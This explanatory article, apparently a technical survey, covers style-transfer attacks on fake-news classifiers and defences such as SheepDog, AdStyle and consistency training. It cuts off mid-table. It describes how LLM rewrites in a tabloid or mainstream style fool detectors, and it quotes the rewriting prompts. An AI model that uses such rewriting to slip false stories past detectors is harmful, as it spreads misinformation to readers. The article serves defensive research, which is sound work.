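# Defending text classifiers against changes of style: consistent outputs, style-invariant representations and their limits

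## What is a style attack, and where in a classifier can a defence act?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or real and fake news. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and training reinforces whatever features predict the label. In news, tone is one such feature, because fabricated stories often sound sensational and reports from established outlets restrained. A fake-news detector can therefore do well on a test set by relying largely on tone. A style attack exploits this by rewriting a text in another style, without changing its content or correct label, so that the classifier errs. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have made such attacks easy, since one short prompt per article is enough.

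Take an invented item from a gossip site:

> SHOCKER! Twelve nurses COLLAPSE after flu jab at Millbrook Hospital, and now bosses have BANNED it!

An LLM that has to write like a mainstream newspaper might turn it into this:

> Millbrook Hospital has stopped offering the influenza vaccine after twelve nurses collapsed following their injections.

Suppose no nurse collapsed and the hospital still gives the vaccine. Then both versions are false. If a detector labels the gossip item fake and the newspaper version real, the difference must come from the wording, because the two make the same claims.

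### From text to label

The usual classifier has two parts. An encoder, typically a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, turns the text into a vector $h$ of several hundred numbers, which is the text's representation. A head, often just one layer of weights, turns $h$ into one score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

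$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the gossip version of the Millbrook item a logit of −1 for "real" and 2 for "fake". Softmax turns these into a 95% probability of "fake". If the newspaper version gets logits of 1 and 0, the probability of "fake" is 27% and the verdict changes to "real".

Two quantities recur in the training of such systems. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label: about 0.05 for the gossip version here and 1.31 for the newspaper version. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities $q$ lies from another, $p$:

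$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence between two predictions is zero when they agree, and about 1.07 for the two Millbrook predictions. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't use the correct label, so it is also zero when both predictions are wrong in the same way.

An LLM can classify text without a purpose-built head. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) prompt a Llama model to answer "fake" or "real" and apply softmax to its logits for those two words. This is zero-shot classification if the model has not been trained on labelled news.

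### What counts as an attack

Attacks on text classifiers work at the level of characters, words or whole sentences. A typo attack might turn "nurses" into "nurzes". A word swap replaces one or two words. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025), changing "Poor stability" to "short stability" in a string of complaints moved a sentiment classifier from a confident "negative" to only 50.2% "positive". Such edits leave most of the text unchanged but often make it slightly odd, so a spelling or grammar check may catch them. A style attack can replace nearly every word and still produce fluent prose.

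Rewording alone does much less damage, though. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three language models paraphrase COVID-19 news with no target style. The F1 score of a detector built on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, fell from 0.930 to 0.922 on the GPT paraphrases and to 0.877 on the most damaging set. A style attack instead rewrites the text in the style that the classifier associates with the wrong class. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify such rewriting as "content camouflage" in their survey of LLM misuse, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*.

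The formal definition goes back at least to *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the first attempt to attack classifiers by style transfer. If a classifier labels a text correctly, a modified version of that text counts as an adversarial example when its true label is unchanged but the classifier now gets it wrong. *MANTIS* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten news, expresses the requirement on content as $c(T(x)) = c(x)$, meaning that the core claim $c$ of the article $x$ survives the transformation $T$. Running the classifier shows whether its answer is wrong, but a human reader has to judge whether the true label is unchanged, and most experiments assume that it is.

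The assumption that a change of style preserves meaning can fail badly. Qi and colleagues' attack rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, poetry or song lyrics, querying the classifier up to 50 times per sentence until its output changed. On film-review sentences, this succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the three models tested. However, annotators who read 200 of the successful rewrites judged that only 49.5% still expressed the original sentiment. This is partly because the search counts any change in output as a success, even when the rewrite has turned praise into complaint and a good classifier should change its output. If the sample is typical, the attack found rewrites that fooled the classifier and kept the original sentiment for somewhat under half of the sentences.

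Sentiment is a hard case because the label depends on tone. News is a better test because the truth of the Millbrook story doesn't depend on how calmly someone tells it, but even there style and content aren't fully separate. "Bosses have BANNED it" suggests a decision by management, which "has stopped offering" does not. A rewriter that added "according to staff" would also change the content, by attributing the claim to a source.

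### The attack on fake-news detectors

Most later work on news builds on the measurements by Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*. For each article in a test set, they gave GPT-3.5 the instruction "Rewrite the following article using the style of" a named publisher. They had real news rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake news in the style of CNN. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they did not query the detector or search for a rewrite that worked. They made one rewrite per article and gave the same set to every detector.

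The experiments used three collections, each with equal numbers of real and fake articles. PolitiFact has 450 articles on politics, GossipCop has 7,916 on celebrities, and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) has 7,500, with a fake half made up of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The 13 detectors were four architectures designed for fake news or similar text, six pretrained language models trained further on the task, and three zero-shot LLMs. Detectors were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for fake and real news. F1 for fake news combines the share of a detector's "fake" verdicts that are right with the share of fake articles it catches, and F1 for real news does the same for real articles. Random guessing on a balanced set gets about 50 points.

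Every detector lost ground on every collection. Five of them show the range, with macro-F1 before and after the attack:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, text-only version | 79.85 → 71.11 | 70.64 → 67.71 | 79.46 → 66.34 |
| BERT | 84.99 → 72.31 | 74.50 → 68.98 | 80.96 → 56.35 |
| RoBERTa | 87.40 → 76.17 | 74.05 → 71.00 | 82.12 → 52.47 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69.61 → 42.13 | 56.30 → 39.59 | 79.97 → 59.63 |
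| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 63.15 → 33.24 | 53.54 → 25.79 | 70.97 → 32.64 |

The largest loss, 38.33 points, leaves LLaMA2-13B at 32.64 on LUN, well below guessing. A detector that had only lost its useful signal would drift towards 50. To score far lower, it has to apply a rule that the attack has reversed. This attack swaps the writing styles of the two classes, so a detector that relied on style alone would get almost everything wrong.

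The results also depend heavily on the training data. The trained detectors lost between 13 and 32 points on LUN, against 3 to 6 on GossipCop. LUN's test articles come from sites that don't appear in its training set, and each kind of fake news in it has a distinctive style. Wu and colleagues think this leads detectors to rely on style.

These were the first such measurements, and they were made on models of that time. Zero-shot models tested in 2026 still have the weakness. In *MANTIS*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash falls from 80.41 to 60.92 on PolitiFact under style rewrites. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) found that three smaller LLMs were less accurate than chance on all three collections under the most damaging of Wu and colleagues' attack sets.

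It is unclear how much of the damage is real, because rewriting an article may change its correct label. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim of an article and judge whether its rewrite entailed that claim, then do the same in reverse. It judged that the claim was entailed for 86 to 89% of pairs. But they ran this check on rewrites in an objective tone, made for training. Rewriting a true story in the voice of a tabloid is riskier, because it can add an exaggeration that makes the story untrue, whereas a false story that becomes vaguer usually stays false.

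Human checks on other rewrites are small and mostly reassuring. An expert working with Tahmasebi and colleagues compared 30 articles with versions in a changed sentiment. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mainly because the rewriter had altered quotations. For *MANTIS*, whose prompt forbids new facts, sources and degrees of certainty, annotators found the claims intact in 58 of 60 pairs. Automatic similarity scores can't replace human checks, because Das and Dodge found paraphrases that scored as very similar to the original but had changed its sentiment. Some papers, such as *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026), state that they assume the label still holds after rewriting. Errors at about these rates could account for a three-point loss on GossipCop, but it is hard to see how they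 could produce a thirty-point loss on LUN.

It is less clear which half of the attack lowers the score. Wu and colleagues also built versions with *The Sun* as the tabloid and *The New York Times* as the respectable outlet. For RoBERTa on LUN, replacing CNN with *The New York Times* changed the score by about one point, while replacing the *National Enquirer* with *The Sun* raised it from 52 to 68. So at least 16 points of that loss came from real news rewritten in a tabloid style. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared articles with versions in four tones. Sensational and emotional rewriting cut the LLMs' accuracy to between 58 and 83% of its original value, while objective or neutral rewriting left their confidence about as trustworthy as before.

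Tahmasebi and colleagues found something different with a close relative of one of those models. Neutral rewriting hurt Llama-3.1-8B more than positive or negative rewriting did, and 10 of the 22 fake PolitiFact articles the model had caught in their original form now passed as real. The two studies used different prompts and rewrites, and nobody has reconciled their results. The disagreement matters for the Millbrook item because a false story in a sober voice is the case a propagandist would care about. Until someone settles it, a defence has to cover both directions.

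### Input, output or representation

A defender can intervene before the encoder, after the head, or between them.

Input-level defences change the text. AdSent, the method of Tahmasebi and colleagues, has an LLM rewrite every article in a neutral tone, in both training and use, and classifies only the rewrite. The two Millbrook items would reach the encoder as nearly the same neutral sentence. This requires an extra LLM call for each article, and the classifier loses any fact that the rewriter drops or distorts. *MANTIS* reports that running AdSent on a set of Chinese news takes about 14 GPU-hours, compared with 0.17 for a detector that uses the original articles.

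An output-level defence changes how the classifier is trained, without changing the text it classifies. The defender generates rewrites of the training articles and adds a penalty, such as the KL divergence, for differences between the predictions for an article and its rewrite. SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues published along with their attack, is an output-level defence. In the Millbrook case, the penalty would push the two predictions, 95% and 27%, towards each other, while cross-entropy on the correct label would push the prediction for the original towards "fake".

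A representation-level defence acts earlier, on the vector $h$. It may penalise the distance between the vectors of a text and its rewrite, or train the encoder adversarially against a second network that predicts the unwanted information from $h$. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection based on Dual-Granularity Adversarial Training* (2025) uses adversarial training to make representations independent of a news item's domain, and the same technique can target style.

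If the two Millbrook items had identical vectors, their outputs would match, because the same head processes both, but their outputs can also match when their vectors differ. On its own, this is not a strong argument for working on the representation. Users of the detector want the right verdict on both items, and an output-level penalty directly encourages the verdicts to agree. A penalty on representations is also limited to the rewrites in its training set, and it may erase information that the head needs. However, an attacker can choose a voice that the defender never trained on, and any trace of style left in the vector could then sway the verdict again. Is it enough for the outputs to agree, or must style also be removed from the representation?

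## How does training for consistent outputs work, and how much does it help?

SheepDog is a form of consistency training because it penalizes a detector for changing its prediction when an article is rewritten in a different tone. An LLM produces the rewrites in advance, so the finished detector needs no rewriting step and runs as fast as an undefended one.

### How SheepDog trains a detector

For every training article, Wu and colleagues randomly pick one sober tone ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and one lurid tone ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). GPT-3.5 then rewrites the article in each tone. Real and fake articles get the same treatment, so the tone of a rewrite does not indicate its label. The prompts name no publisher, but a "sensational" rewrite probably resembles one in the style of the *National Enquirer*, so the publisher attacks don't test the classifier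 on wholly unfamiliar styles.

The detector is RoBERTa with a one-layer head. It classifies the original and both rewrites, and training minimises the sum of three losses, all with the same weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The detection loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{news}}$, is the cross-entropy of the prediction for the original article. The rewrites play no part in it. They come in through the style alignment loss, which is the mean KL divergence between the prediction for the original, $p$, and the predictions for the sober rewrite, $p_R$, and the lurid one, $p_F$:

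$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_F)\right]$$

The remaining term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$, trains the detector to predict why an article is fake. GPT-3.5 labels each fake training article "yes" or "no" for four faults: no credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and conflict with reputable sources. For real articles, all four labels are "no". A second head on the same encoder learns to predict these labels, which is meant to make the encoder focus on content. The detector can also give the predicted faults as reasons for its verdict.

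This auxiliary task covers the rewrites as well as the originals. The target for a rewrite of a real article is always four noes, while the target for a rewrite of a fake one should include at least one yes, so the second head more or less teaches the encoder which rewrites come from fake articles. SheepDog is therefore not a pure consistency method, because its training on the rewrites also uses some information about the correct label.

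### The alignment loss on one article

In the Millbrook example, the detector gave the gossip version a 95% probability of "fake" and the newspaper version 27%. If the newspaper version serves as the sober rewrite and a lurid rewrite gets 90%, their divergences from the original gossip version are 1.07 and 0.02, and the alignment loss is the mean, 0.55. The detection loss on the original is only 0.05, so nearly all the loss comes from the newspaper version.

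The obvious alternative is labelled augmentation, which adds the rewrites to the training set under the original's label and trains on them with cross-entropy. For the newspaper version, this would give a loss of 1.31, compared with 1.07 for the KL divergence. The gradients are even closer. If the prediction for the original stays fixed, the gradient on the "fake" logit of the newspaper version has a magnitude of 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 with the KL divergence and 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 with cross-entropy. Both losses raise that logit. As the detector becomes certain of the correct label for the original, the KL divergence approaches the cross-entropy of the rewrite, and the two methods become equivalent.

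The alignment loss and cross-entropy on the rewrite can push in opposite directions when the detector gets the original wrong. Suppose a story is fake, and the detector gives the original gossip version only a 5% probability of "fake" but the newspaper rewrite 80%. The alignment loss uses the prediction for the original as its target, so the divergence is 1.34 and training pushes the 80% down towards 5%, copying the error to the rewrite. Cross-entropy on the rewrite would be 0.22 and would push the 80% up.

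During training, the detection loss limits the harm done by matching a rewrite's output to a wrong prediction on the original. If the detector gave a gossip-style version of a fake article a 5% probability of being fake, the detection loss would be 3.0, which pushes the prediction strongly towards "fake". Once the detector classifies the original correctly, the consistency target is correct too. A new article has no label to provide this correction, so a perfectly consistent detector that misjudges the original also misjudges all its rewrites.

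If the divergence between the outputs for two texts is small, their probabilities of "fake" must be close. By Pinsker's inequality, they can differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 keeps them within ten percentage points of each other. This bound applies only to the measured pair, not to another article or to the same article in a tone that training left out.

Copying is also harmful if the rewriter has altered the facts. Wu and colleagues' sample rewrite is of a story about Barack Obama's daughter Malia. The original mentions photos "of her smoking marijuana at a concert", but in the objective version the photos show her "allegedly smoking marijuana". The alignment loss treats the added "allegedly" as a change of style, and labelled augmentation would too.

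### SheepDog under attack

The table gives macro-F1 on Wu and colleagues' four attack sets, for plain RoBERTa and then for SheepDog on the same encoder.

| Real news as / fake news as | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.40 → 88.39 | 74.05 → 75.75 | 82.12 → 93.04 |
| *National Enquirer* / CNN | 76.17 → 80.99 | 71.00 → 74.45 | 52.47 → 85.63 |
| *National Enquirer* / *New York Times* | 74.95 → 79.89 | 70.47 → 74.38 | 53.62 → 86.06 |
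| *The Sun* / CNN | 78.28 → 82.36 | 72.56 → 75.95 | 68.31 → 87.89 |
| *The Sun* / *New York Times* | 77.05 → 81.24 | 72.02 → 75.88 | 69.46 → 88.32 |

SheepDog is better in every cell, and the defence doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered articles. The benefit varies a lot, though, from three to four points on GossipCop and four to five on PolitiFact to between 19 and 33 on LUN.

If SheepDog's outputs were fully consistent, it would score the same with and without an attack. On PolitiFact, its score still falls by 7.4 points under the first attack, compared with 11.2 for RoBERTa, so the training removes about a third of the loss. On LUN, it removes three quarters. Some of the remaining loss may come from attack rewrites that changed the correct label, and a classifier should change its output for those.

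On LUN, SheepDog gains 11 points even without an attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar publishers in LUN's test set, whose house styles a style-dependent detector has never learned. If so, much of the LUN result reflects better generalisation to new sources, which is welcome but not quite what the attack was meant to measure. SheepDog has done less well in retests on other rewrites. In *MANTIS*, for example, it scored below plain RoBERTa on restyled PolitiFact articles.

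In an ablation, Wu and colleagues removed parts of SheepDog and repeated the first attack. Almost all of the improvement came from the rewrites and the alignment loss. Without them, the scores on PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN are 76.71, 70.98 and 53.27, about the same as plain RoBERTa's. Without the prediction of reasons, the scores are 80.73, 73.74 and 84.83, all within a point of the full method.

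However, that second variant drops both the rewrites and the alignment loss. Isolating the effect of the loss would require a comparison with RoBERTa trained on the same labeled rewrites without the alignment loss. Wu and colleagues didn't run this variant, so their ablation shows only the combined effect of the rewrites and the loss.

They came closest to testing the rewrites alone with a different model, LLaMA2-13B, which they fine-tuned once on the original articles and once on the originals plus labelled rewrites, with no alignment loss in either case. The rewrites raised macro-F1 under attack from 36.96 to 44.44 on PolitiFact, from 47.83 to 56.06 on GossipCop and from 34.31 to 42.22 on LUN. Labelled rewrites alone therefore added about eight points, but the detector was still worse than guessing on two of the three collections. Adding rewrites of two example articles to the prompt of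 GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, gained about three points, but so did adding two more ordinary examples.

SheepDog's results can depend heavily on the tones chosen for the rewrites. In what they present as a test of stability, Wu and colleagues trained it with one fixed pair of tones at a time. The four possible pairs gave similar scores on PolitiFact and GossipCop. On LUN, the two pairs with a "sensational" rewrite scored about 86, while the two with an "emotionally triggering" rewrite scored only about 77. The loss function was the same throughout, so the difference of about nine points came from the tone named in the rewriting prompt.

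### UDA and generic rewrites

The consistency loss predates SheepDog and was originally meant for learning from unlabelled texts. UDA, the method in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019), applies cross-entropy to a small labelled set and a consistency loss to a large unlabelled one. It creates a second version of each unlabelled text by translating it into French and back. With 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, UDA reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

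Xie and colleagues explain this by picturing texts as points and linking any two that the augmentation can turn into each other. Labelled augmentation spreads a label only to texts one link away from a labelled text. A consistency loss spreads it further, from one unlabelled text to the next, until it covers the whole connected group. SheepDog can't use this advantage, because every article in its training set already has a label.

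UDA also includes two precautions against copying errors. It computes the target with a frozen copy of the model, so the loss changes only the prediction for the altered text. Wu and colleagues don't describe using a frozen copy in SheepDog, and without one, a confident error on a rewrite can make the prediction for the original text worse too. In its image experiments, UDA also skips examples on which the model is unsure, which removes doubtful targets but not confident mistakes.

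Training for consistent outputs can help even without unlabelled texts. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, using ten labelled examples per class. Where the method worked, the labelled texts alone gave 20 to 48% of the improvement that the full unlabelled set gave. Replacing 30% of the words at random worked as well as translation for judging the sentiment of reviews. It worked much better on biomedical text, where, with all the unlabelled data, it raised F1 by 6 points while translation lowered it by 7.5. But the baseline saw no altered texts, so this experiment, like SheepDog's ablation, doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra texts.

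Wu and colleagues included this labelled-only form of UDA among their detectors. Under the first attack, it lost 10.1 points on PolitiFact, 4.5 on GossipCop and 20.7 on LUN. Plain BERT is the fairer comparison, because UDA uses BERT as its encoder. BERT lost 12.7, 5.5 and 24.6 points, so UDA reduced the loss by between one and four points on each collection. Plain RoBERTa lost 11.2, 3.1 and 29.7 points, which is less than UDA on GossipCop but more on the other two.

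SheepDog also exists in a BERT version, which allows a more useful comparison. These are the macro-F1 scores under the first attack:

| Training of BERT | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles only | 72.31 | 68.98 | 56.35 |
| UDA: consistency across translations | 77.60 | 69.68 | 62.23 |
| SheepDog: consistency across tones | 81.37 | 73.54 | 80.36 |

UDA and SheepDog both penalise inconsistent outputs, and they use the same encoder and the same labelled articles. SheepDog scores nearly four points higher on PolitiFact and GossipCop and 18 points higher on LUN, mainly because its rewrites are different. Its prediction of reasons accounts for a little of the gain. Small differences may not be reliable, since Wu and colleagues give plain BERT's score on LUN as 56.35 in one place and 53.97 in another, but the 18-point gap is far larger than that discrepancy.

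This is probably because translating a text into another language and back changes its words but mostly keeps its tone. A gossip item, for example, still reads like gossip, though slightly clumsier. Training on such pairs makes the detector insensitive to word choice but does little to reduce its reliance on tone.

### AdStyle's search for difficult rewrites

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) try to optimise the choice of rewrites with a method called AdStyle, described in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*. They argue that fixed prompts such as SheepDog's may not use the tones that confuse a given detector, and that the detector may memorise the tones they do use.

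AdStyle trains in ten rounds. In each round, GPT-3.5 receives the rewriting prompts from earlier rounds, with scores for the detector's performance on each, and generates 30 new prompts that should make detection harder. AdStyle rewrites 30 training articles with each candidate prompt and measures the detector's AUC on the results. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best candidate brings the AUC close to 0.5. Park and colleagues avoid prompts that push it far below 0.5, because they take reversed predictions as a sign that the rewriting has damaged the content.

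Three of the 30 candidates then go into training. The selection rule combines three properties of each candidate $c$:

- Its direction, $z_c$, is the average BERT vector of the rewritten articles minus that of the originals.
- Its adversarialness is $s_{\text{adv}} = 1 - 1.8\,|\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5|$, which runs from 0.1 for a harmless prompt to 1 for a completely confusing one.
- Its coherency, $s_{\text{coh}}$, is the share of article pairs that an LLM judges to have the same meaning, rescaled to the same range.

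AdStyle multiplies the vector by both numbers, giving $\hat z_c = z_c \cdot s_{\text{adv}} \cdot s_{\text{coh}}$. A prompt that lowers the AUC to 0.6 has an adversarialness of 0.82, and one that leaves it at 0.9 has 0.28. If both have a coherency of 0.9, the first vector keeps 74% of its length and the second 25%. AdStyle then uses the starting step of the k-means++ clustering algorithm to pick three vectors that lie far apart. Weak or incoherent prompts have short vectors, which lie close together near zero, so this step tends to pick strong prompts that change the text in different ways.

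The three prompts AdStyle selects specify stranger styles than any in SheepDog, including "a sarcastic and mocking tone" and a "nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror". AdStyle applies these prompts to the whole training set and trains on both the originals and the rewrites with ordinary cross-entropy. It has no consistency loss, so it is a form of labelled augmentation.

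Park and colleagues compared the methods on PolitiFact, GossipCop and Constraint, a collection of social media posts about COVID-19. Their attack is milder than Wu and colleagues'. They rewrote the test set in the style of one publisher at a time, so real and fake news ended up in the same style instead of swapping styles. The table shows the AUC averaged over four publishers. The results in brackets are for a detector trained on a tenth of the data.

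| Training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles only | 0.855 (0.611) | 0.845 (0.692) | 0.874 (0.819) |
| UDA | 0.856 (0.624) | 0.859 (0.738) | 0.930 (0.862) |
| SheepDog | 0.901 (0.653) | 0.867 (0.750) | 0.963 (0.893) |
| AdStyle | 0.940 (0.783) | 0.872 (0.813) | 0.972 (0.922) |

AdStyle, which doesn't use a consistency loss, performs best in every comparison. With the full training data, it clearly beats SheepDog only on PolitiFact. Its lead is much larger with little training data, particularly on PolitiFact. UDA doesn't improve the detector on the full PolitiFact set, which again suggests that training for consistency across the wrong rewrites helps little.

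Comparing AdStyle with SheepDog doesn't cleanly separate the effect of labels from that of consistency, because the methods also differ in how many rewrites they use. AdStyle chooses three new prompts in each of ten rounds, so an article can appear in 30 rewritten forms, while SheepDog uses two at a time. For GossipCop's roughly 6,300 training articles, AdStyle's 30 forms would total about 190,000 rewrites.

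The ablation on PolitiFact indicates that the feedback steering AdStyle's search towards difficult prompts matters much more than the elaborate selection at the end. Averaged over the four attacks, the full method reaches 0.940, while choosing three prompts at random from the 30 candidates still gives 0.930. That difference could easily be noise, since the test set has only about 155 articles. It is also likely to be small because the selection rule ranks candidates using AUCs from 30 articles, which have a standard error of roughly 0.1 near the guessing level. Removing the feedback, by withholding the earlier prompts and scores from GPT-3.5, lowers the result to 0.883.

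That 0.883 is also below SheepDog's 0.901, so labelled rewrites from an unguided LLM did slightly worse than a consistency loss with four hand-picked tones. This is the only hint in the news experiments that the consistency loss may add something. The evidence is weak, because the tones also differ and the gap is only 0.018 on 155 articles.

Park and colleagues also compared the rewrites themselves. AdStyle's had a perplexity of 9.05, against 4.26 for SheepDog's, so they were much harder for the detector's language model to predict, although their vocabulary was less varied. Rewrites seem to help when their prose is unlike anything in the encoder's pretraining data.

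### The loss or the rewrites?

The missing comparison, with the same model and the same augmented data and only the training method changed, exists for images. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, begin with a theoretical case in which a linear model has to learn the weights of $d$ features from $N$ noisy examples. The augmentation disturbs $d_{\text{aug}}$ of the dimensions and leaves the answer unchanged. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the expected excess errors are

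$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \ \text{ for consistency,} \qquad \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N} \ \text{ for labelled augmentation,}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$. Requiring equal outputs removes the disturbed dimensions from the problem outright. Labelled augmentation has to find out from noisy labels that they don't matter. With 30 features, 25 of them disturbed, 50 examples and a variance of 1, the error is 0.1 with consistency and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 with labels.

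In practice the advantage was smaller. Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures from 100 classes, with seven altered copies of each picture. Accuracy was 62.8% without the copies, 69.4% with labelled copies and 70.6% with a consistency penalty on the outputs. Most of the gain therefore came from adding labelled copies, and switching to the consistency penalty added 1.2 points. The penalty's advantage over labelled copies was 2.1 points with one copy per picture and 1.0 with 15. This suggests that consistency training helps most when there are few rewrites, as in SheepDog.

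Even this advantage depends on the settings. When Yang and colleagues made the penalty much weaker or stronger, consistency training did worse than labelled augmentation. It also did worse, by 0.7 points, when they applied ten transformations in a row to each picture, and they suspect that such heavy distortion had changed what the pictures showed. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) also warns about augmentations that can alter the label. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022), however, found that an alignment penalty helps models become robust, especially if it is a squared distance (known as logit pairing when it acts on logits). SheepDog gives its alignment loss a weight of one, and Wu and colleagues report no attempt to tune it.

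For news detectors, most of the gain seems to come from training on the right rewrites. Changing the tone requested in the rewriting prompt changed SheepDog's score by nine points on LUN, and AdStyle did better than SheepDog without a consistency loss. Variety alone isn't enough. When *MANTIS* fine-tuned a Llama model with labels alone, macro-F1 on restyled PolitiFact articles was 88.7 without rewrites, 88.4 with a random rewrite of each article, and 90.7 with whichever of six rewrites was currently hardest for the model.

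The consistency loss probably adds a point or two to that, if the image results carry over to text. Such a small gain would fit the Millbrook calculation, where the alignment loss and the labelled loss pushed the newspaper version in the same direction by almost the same amount. The case for a consistency loss is much stronger when a defender has many articles that nobody has fact-checked, because it needs only the articles and their rewrites, while labelled augmentation can't use articles without labels.

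## Can two texts get the same output and still be represented differently?

Yes, and this is normal in a fake-news detector. The classifier consists of an encoder $h$ followed by a head $g$, so its prediction for a text $x$ is $g(h(x))$. If the encoder gives a text and its rewrite the same vector, $h(x) = h(x')$, then any head will give them the same prediction. But different vectors can also get the same prediction, because the head reduces several hundred numbers to one.

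### What the head leaves free

With two classes and a one-layer head, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Call this difference the score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ holds the head's weights for "fake" minus its weights for "real" and $b$ is a constant. The probability of "fake" is then $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and two texts get the same prediction exactly when

$$w \cdot (h(x) - h(x')) = 0.$$

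That condition is a single equation. A base-size BERT or RoBERTa represents each text as a vector of 768 numbers, so two vectors can satisfy the equation and still differ along any of 767 independent directions.

Suppose the encoder represents a gossip item as (0.2, 5) and its sober rewrite as (0.2, −5), and the head has weights (1, 0) and no constant. Both texts score 0.2, which is a 55% probability of "fake", although their vectors are 10 apart. If the second coordinate measures how lurid the prose is, the encoder has kept that information but the head doesn't use it.

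An output-level penalty does not directly reduce that gap. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the rewrite's vector is $(q - p)\,w$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of "fake" for the original and the rewrite. It always points along $w$, which here is the first coordinate. The second coordinate may still change, because all texts share the encoder's weights, but the change can widen the gap as well as narrow it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for consistent outputs, and its internal activations for the paired prompts moved further apart.

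In language models given damaged input, too, the size of the change in the representations does not always match the size of the change in the output. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), keyboard typos and random character swaps changed the representations more than any other kind of damage, but the typos disturbed the output less than the swaps did. Some of the internal change is an artefact, because a misspelt word breaks into different tokens and the vectors no longer line up word for word.

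Equal outputs constrain the representation more when there are many classes. With $K$ classes, they fix it along up to $K - 1$ directions, compared with one direction for two classes. A language model that predicts the next token has tens of thousands of classes, far more than its vectors have dimensions. If the weights for those tokens span the whole space, two texts with exactly the same next-token probabilities must also have the same final vector. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, call this requirement on the weights the diversity condition and point out that GPT-2 easily meets it. If a zero-shot detector compares only the logits for "fake" and "real", equal outputs again fix only one direction.

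### When leftover style matters

If the defender freezes both the encoder and the head, and the system outputs only verdicts, the distance of 10 between the two vectors has no consequences, because a difference along the second coordinate alone can't change a verdict.

That stops being true when the head changes. Suppose another team reuses the encoder for a different task, with a new head whose weights are (1, 0.1). The gossip item now scores 0.7 and the sober rewrite −0.3, so they fall into different classes.

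Further training can also undo the consistency. A later update might use a new fake article with the vector (0.2, 5), without a rewrite beside it. The gradient of the cross-entropy on the head's weights is the prediction error times the vector, or $-0.45 \times (0.2, 5)$. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from (1, 0) to about (1.01, 0.23). The lurid version then has a 79% probability of "fake" and the sober one 28%. This can happen in a single ordinary update because the representation still contains the large second coordinate, and training can give it weight.

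The effect of a style that wasn't in the training set is less clear. The training tones may move a text only along the second coordinate, while a new voice also moves it by −0.3 along the first. The score then drops from 0.2 to −0.1 and the verdict changes. An encoder that no longer represented tone might not have moved the text at all, but matching vectors on the known tones doesn't prove that a new one would leave the text's position unchanged. Whether defenders match outputs or representations, they can only hope that the training generalises to new styles.

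How much the head matters in practice is clear from an experiment by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained BERT normally on data with a misleading cue, threw away the head, and trained a new one on a small set in which each combination of cue and label was equally common. The encoder stayed as it was. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" wrongly suggest a contradiction. The other was to spot toxic comments, where the cue is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The score is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the classifier handles worst:

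| Task | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
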